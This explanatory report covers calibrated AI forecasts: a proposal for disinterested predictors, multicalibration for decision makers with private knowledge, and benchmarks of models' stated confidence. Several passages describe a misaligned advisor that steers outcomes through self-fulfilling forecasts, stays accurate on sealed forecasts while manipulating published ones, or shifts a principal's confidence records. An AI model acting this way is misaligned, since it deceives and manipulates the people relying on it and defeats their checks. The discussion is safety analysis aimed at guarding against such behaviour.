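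The paper uses a random walk to show what consequence-invariance rules out. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and if a predictor forecasts a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could therefore steer the number while remaining perfectly calibrated. In this example, consequence-invariance requires it to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a move up at −5, it must forecast a 60% chance of a move down at +5, so it cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

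### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the release rule in place, raises the odds of the specified harm by more than a set threshold compared with never answering. The proof groups predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss.

1. Among randomly initialised predictors, let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band.
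2. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous share of a band by more than $C$.
3. At any point in training, the dangerous share of each band is then at most $C \times R$. Averaging over the bands gives

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R .$$

If one in a billion predictors in the worst band were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The safety case depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

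Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem does not assume independence. The errors might well be correlated, because a single learned tendency to understate one kind of risk could produce thousands of them.

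They argue that $C$ is small because training receives no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is plausible for harm that would not improve the fit to the training data, but it describes how training usually behaves and is not a proof. Researchers could refute it by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training loss, though failing to find any would not confirm it.

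The paper also states several limits. Safety is relative to the probabilities that the data support, so the predictor may miss a danger that the data do not reveal. The paper does not address honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or data chosen to cause harm. The theorem covers one predictor, not several that interact. It also treats giving no answer as the safe option, which may be wrong for a doctor with an urgent case. The paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but does not provide a complete algorithm for it.

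### Inspecting the training or the record

A principal needs only a record of forecasts and outcomes to rely on an advisor's calibration. To rely on a predictor being disinterested, she needs to know what data the developer used, what the training rewarded and how the developer chose the final version. She cannot learn this from the outcome record, since a predictor that settled on 90% by accident would have the same record as one that chose it for profit. Unless she trained the predictor herself, she has to trust the developer or an outside auditor.

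Many current AI systems would fail such an inspection. Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. They also rule out starting from an existing language model.

The two approaches can conflict. A principal who keeps whichever advisor has the best accuracy score after deployment selects advisors by the consequences of their forecasts. In the bank example, she would keep the one that predicts a run with certainty. Under the disinterested-predictor proposal, developers may add new outcomes to the dataset for later training but may not choose between versions based on their errors after deployment.

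She can avoid this by scoring only sealed forecasts, which nobody reads or acts on until the outcome is known. Earlier proposals for AI oracles similarly asked about situations that the answer could not influence. But sealed forecasts test only how the advisor behaves when its forecasts can't affect the outcome. If it can tell which forecasts she will publish, it can be accurate on the sealed ones and still announce 90% for the banks.

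## Whether people and current language models meet the assumptions

The case for acting on a forecast as if it were true assumes that the principal best-responds, that she knows nothing relevant beyond the forecast, and that the forecasts are calibrated or she can recalibrate them. Experiments show that people often do not best-respond, and a doctor who has examined her patient has relevant information beyond the forecast. The probabilities that current language models state are often badly calibrated. Recalibration can fix much of this, but it requires enough past outcomes on similar questions.

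### When the doctor knows something the advisor does not

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 blog post that calibrated forecasts are enough for good decisions only if the decision maker has no other information. In her view, the claim that calibration is sufficient can seem almost tautological, because it assumes that the person will decide on the forecast alone. Hospitals keep doctors involved because they expect doctors to notice things that a model misses. If doctors only followed the forecasts, the hospital could automate the decision.

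*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a decision maker's extra knowledge can make calibrated forecasts hard to use well. Suppose a doctor must decide which of 400 patients to treat with an antibiotic. The advisor sees each patient's blood test, and the doctor sees whether the patient has a fever. She is confident that patients with a fever need the drug and doubtful that the others do.

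| Forecast | Doctor's own view | Patients | Share who need treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Doubtful | 100 | 10% |
| 0.6 | Doubtful | 100 | 80% |
| 0.6 | Confident | 100 | 40% |
| 0.9 | Confident | 100 | 90% |

The forecasts are calibrated, since 80 + 40 = 120 of the 200 patients with a forecast of 0.6 need treatment. Her own judgement is also sound overall, as 65% of the patients she is confident about need treatment, compared with 45% of those she doubts. But among the patients with a forecast of 0.6, those she is confident about need treatment less often than those she doubts, perhaps because a fever with a middling blood test usually means a virus.

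With the payoffs of the treatment example, she earns 120 if she acts on the forecast alone and treats everyone with a forecast of 0.6 or 0.9. If she treats only when the forecast and her own view both favour it, she earns 60. She would earn 140 under the best policy, but among patients at 0.6 she would have to treat those she doubts and refuse those she is confident about.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational decision maker would not do this, because if she treats one patient, she should also treat any other for whom her own confidence and the advisor's are both at least as high. Every policy that follows this rule earns at most 120 here. They prove that infinitely many such cases exist, even when each forecast is the exact probability given everything the advisor observes.

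The payoff floor still protects her, because she earns far more than the 0 she would get by treating nobody. But she loses part of the value of her own examination, and she can lose much more if she combines the examination with the forecast intuitively.

### Recalibrating for each level of confidence

The problem disappears if the true rate never falls when the doctor's confidence and the advisor's both stay the same or rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property human-alignment, and they prove that multicalibration with respect to her own confidence is enough to achieve it. In the example, she would recalibrate the forecasts separately for the two groups of patients, so a forecast of 0.6 would become 0.8 for those she doubts and 0.4 for those she is confident about. She could then act on the new forecasts as if they were true and earn the full 140.

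The guarantee weakens gradually as the correction becomes less accurate. In the treatment problem, if the forecasts are multicalibrated to within $\alpha/2$ at each level of confidence, a rational doctor could follow a policy that comes within $2.5\alpha$ per patient of the best one. With an error of 0.02, that policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.1 per patient. The groups do not overlap, so the doctor can recalibrate each one separately with ordinary methods, and three or four levels of confidence may be enough.

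She has to write down her view before she sees the forecast, and whoever corrects the forecasts needs that record. If the advisor is misaligned, she should correct the forecasts herself, because telling it how confident she was about each patient would reveal which decisions it could most easily sway.

Her level of confidence also only summarizes what she knows. She may be equally confident about two patients for quite different reasons, and the correction treats both patients alike. Agreement protocols can draw out more of her knowledge, but they take many rounds of conversation.

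Hullman also objects that doctors and hospitals may have to show that a particular decision was not negligent, and recalibration does not answer this objection. Calibrated forecasters can disagree about individual patients, as the blood-test and scan models did, so a good average record does not show that a doctor made the best use of the information about one patient.

### Whether people's own information helps

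Hullman leaves open whether experts have useful information that models lack. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined existing data on 471 people in the United States who made 15,063 predictions. The participants judged the period of a painting, whether an online comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence.

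The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | People alone | People with advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 72.7% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Sarcasm | 82.5% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Cities | 79.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Census | 77.3% | 79.9% | 80.0% |

Advice helped people in every task, but they did better than the AI alone only in the cities task, and only slightly. The AI's confidence and the participants' were also best aligned in that task. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways. The census task had the worst alignment, yet people with advice came within 0.1 points of the AI. In the art and sarcasm tasks, people would have done better by adopting the AI's probabilities than by adjusting their own.

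### The card-guessing experiment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise the guess. Each correct final guess earned £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

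The researchers gave three groups of about 100 people forecasts from an AI that was perfectly calibrated by design. Each forecast applied to two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the forecast implied and one with fewer. One group saw an unbiased sample of the cards, and another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the forecast. The third group saw a misleading sample, with extra black cards from the redder piles and extra red cards from the blacker ones. People in this group tended to be more confident in red when red was less likely than the AI forecast, like the doctor with the feverish patients.

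After first guessing the less likely colour, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. But the groups saw different cards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI's confidence.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test. It saw cards biased in the same way as the misaligned group's, but the researchers had used data from another 302 people to recalibrate the AI's forecasts for different levels of human confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants finally chose the more likely colour about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The odds in favour of this gain were more than 100 to 1 when the first guess was right, but only 2.6 to 1 when it was wrong.

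Multicalibration therefore helped only slightly. The correction was incomplete, and participants still had to decide how far to follow the new forecasts. The experiment did not test what they would have earned by best-responding to those forecasts.

### Why exaggerated advice can help people

People often ignore advice they would do better to follow. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used the same four tasks on art, sarcasm, cities and income, and found that participants changed their answers only about half the time after receiving advice. The advice was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. It was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which the researchers used in place of an AI.

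Researchers trained a small neural network to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They then used it to find the restatement of the advice that would most improve people's final answers. This restatement made the advice sound more confident than it was.

This could help, for example, a doctor who has no useful information of her own but averages the advisor's forecast with her starting estimate of 0.3. A calibrated forecast of 0.6 brings her to 0.45, so she wrongly withholds treatment. If the advisor says 0.8 instead, she reaches 0.55 and treats the patient, which is the best response to the calibrated forecast.

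The researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. They repeated the art and cities tasks in the United Kingdom with 50 people per task, and there the exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on art and 1.7 on cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

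These gains depended on good advice, which was right on 90% of the art questions, while people in the earlier sample answered only 64% correctly on their own. Exaggeration would do harm where the person knows more than the advisor, because it pushes her to rely less on what she knows. The study did not test experts or let people learn from results, and Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method is not ready for practical use.

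A principal who worries about the advisor's goals has another reason not to let it exaggerate for her own good. She would lose the protection of a calibration test, which prevents an advisor from making its forecasts more extreme than its knowledge justifies. If her staff underuse forecasts, she can check and correct the forecasts first, then change how she presents them to her staff.

### When a miscalibrated AI teaches better calibration

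An AI's stated confidence can also change how confident people are when they work without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 people without medical training. They judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer.

Participants practised on 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. They judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, and then took a test with neither answers nor AI. The same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, made the predictions for everyone, but the researchers displayed them in three ways:

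- One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model.
- Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the images.
- A control group saw only the predicted type of cell.

The study measured calibration error as the average squared gap between people's probabilities and the actual rates. Among people who had seen the cautious probabilities, the error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so a typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The error did not improve in the other two groups. Accuracy started near 70% and rose by three or four points in all three groups.

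The participants were far too certain at the start. When they said 90%, the true chance was only about two thirds. They learned from the cautious AI to give less extreme probabilities in general, but not which images were hard to judge. The recalibrated AI's high confidence was justified, but novices who copied that confidence would have been wrong more often.

This result shows that the principal's own confidence can change after she has worked with an AI. It does not contradict the theorems about acting on calibrated forecasts, because participants took the final test without forecasts. If the principal has recalibrated the forecasts for each level of her confidence, she needs to check that the correction still works. Otherwise, an advisor could gradually change what "confident" means in her records without her noticing.

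### Using a written rule

Together, the experiments contradict the assumption that people best-respond to calibrated forecasts without help, but they do not show that best-responding is a bad rule. In the card game and in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, people chose freely how much weight to give the advice and often gave it too little.

An organisation could follow the theory more closely by writing the rule down. For example, a hospital might recalibrate each forecast for the doctor's recorded view and treat whenever the result is at least 1/2. It could still let doctors overrule the forecast, as long as it recorded their reasons and checked whether the overruled cases turned out better. None of these studies tested such a rule, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The rule would also not help with evidence that doctors cannot easily express as a level of confidence.

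### How well current models know when they are right

Modern language models can state a probability for almost any question, but these probabilities vary widely in quality. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that the models could not know.

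Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both about 0.103. Choosing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question despite its good score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and book questions and scored 0.367 overall, even though it was newer than several better-calibrated Google models.

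Newer models also differ from each other and from task to task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values from charts and answer 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models answered the document questions three times with only the relevant files and three times with those files hidden among irrelevant ones.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share correct |
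|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant and irrelevant documents | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant and irrelevant documents | 88.2% | 80.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated almost the same confidence whether the task was easy or hard. It looks well calibrated on charts only because nearly all its answers there were correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on charts, close to calibrated when given the relevant documents, and overconfident when it had to search through irrelevant ones.

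The document results probably overstate the models' overconfidence. Sánchez audited the automatic grader and found that it often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong in the harder condition came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half. Under both gradings, high stated confidence did not reliably rule out an error.

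### Predicting success on unsolved problems

The largest gap comes from a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent almost three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or unclearly stated.

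For the remaining 87, the model's average probability of success was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every conjecture. Its ranking was still useful, since a randomly chosen conjecture that it settled had a 71% chance of having a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen one that it did not. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising way to simplify a problem for a full proof.

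The model settled nine open conjectures, so its overconfidence does not reflect a lack of mathematical ability. But it was forecasting its own future work, and the researchers did not fix how much effort it would put into each problem. It might not make the same errors when forecasting events it does not influence.

### Forecasts of real events

AI systems have become much better at forecasting real events, but most comparisons measure overall accuracy, not calibration. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was no longer distinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best of these systems searched for current information and combined several models' forecasts.

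The comparison uses forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024, which the institute adjusts statistically for newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human standard. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026 avoided this problem by having ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems answer the same 99 questions. The professionals' combined forecasts were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals each still outscored every AI system. In mid-2025, the professionals' combined forecasts had won clearly.

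Models do much worse without search tools. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events from after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who predicted the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored 0.216. Newer and larger Claude models did no better than the others. Some of these events happened before the newer models' training data ended, so even this small advantage may overstate how well the models forecast.

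These scores do not measure whether events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, so a principal still has to check calibration on her own kind of question.

### How training affects stated confidence

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. This training uses a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best by giving accurate probabilities. Later training often rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. If the reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model gets no less reward for stating 98% when its chance of being right is 82%.

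Research on earlier models fits this explanation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kapoor and colleagues found that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probabilities. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues, who found that imitating example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while several reward-based methods produce overconfidence.

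*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also tested six current models on judgements about authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or higher for wrong answers. This is a narrow case study, but it shows that even ranking a model's answers by confidence does not always help identify which are more likely to be correct.

Reward-based training does not always make models overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on the questions in *ConfidenceBench*, and giving GPT-5 more time to reason generally improved its score. Developers could also reward accurate probabilities directly, but an advisor whose forecasts affect events could then get a higher reward by making the outcome easier to predict.

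### How well recalibration works

A simple correction can remove most of the miscalibration without changing which answer the model prefers. For the AI in the blood-cell study, the researchers used a formula that multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a constant:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $q$ is the corrected one. An $\alpha$ above 1 makes the forecasts more extreme, and an $\alpha$ below 1 moves them towards 50%. The correction reduced the AI's calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005, so a typical gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 7, while its accuracy stayed at 94%. Developers of forecasting systems use such corrections too. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines news searches and several forecasts with a separate statistical correction for the biases of language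 models.

The tally method would also improve the forecasts about open conjectures. Applying it to each row of the table lowers the model's Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.083. The lower figure is too optimistic, because the correction is tested on the same outcomes used to make it. Always forecasting 10% would score 0.093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from learning how rarely the model succeeds, and only a little comes from the model's ranking of the conjectures.

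Recalibration cannot add distinctions that the model does not make. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked with only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. The principal could treat each answer as 83% likely to be correct, which would be calibrated but would not tell her which answers to check.

She may also need multicalibration, depending on where her groups come from. In an earlier study, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues compared correction methods on tables, images and text. They found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, so further correction was often unnecessary. It could help models that started out poorly calibrated, though ordinary recalibration sometimes worked as well. The largest language models in the study had 90 million parameters, tiny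 by current standards, so the findings may not apply to today's models. The findings also don't settle whether a doctor with private information needs multicalibration, because the AI in the card game was perfectly calibrated and still needed correction for groups defined by what the participants had seen.

Differences between tasks create a similar need. Suppose a company learns from the document questions that it should read GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% as 83%. If it applies the same correction to charts, where the model is right 97% of the time, its corrected forecasts will be 14 points too low. For open conjectures the correction would be far too small, since Sol Ultra settled only three of the eight that it gave a probability in the eighties. The company should therefore collect outcomes separately for each kind of task before it relies on the forecasts.
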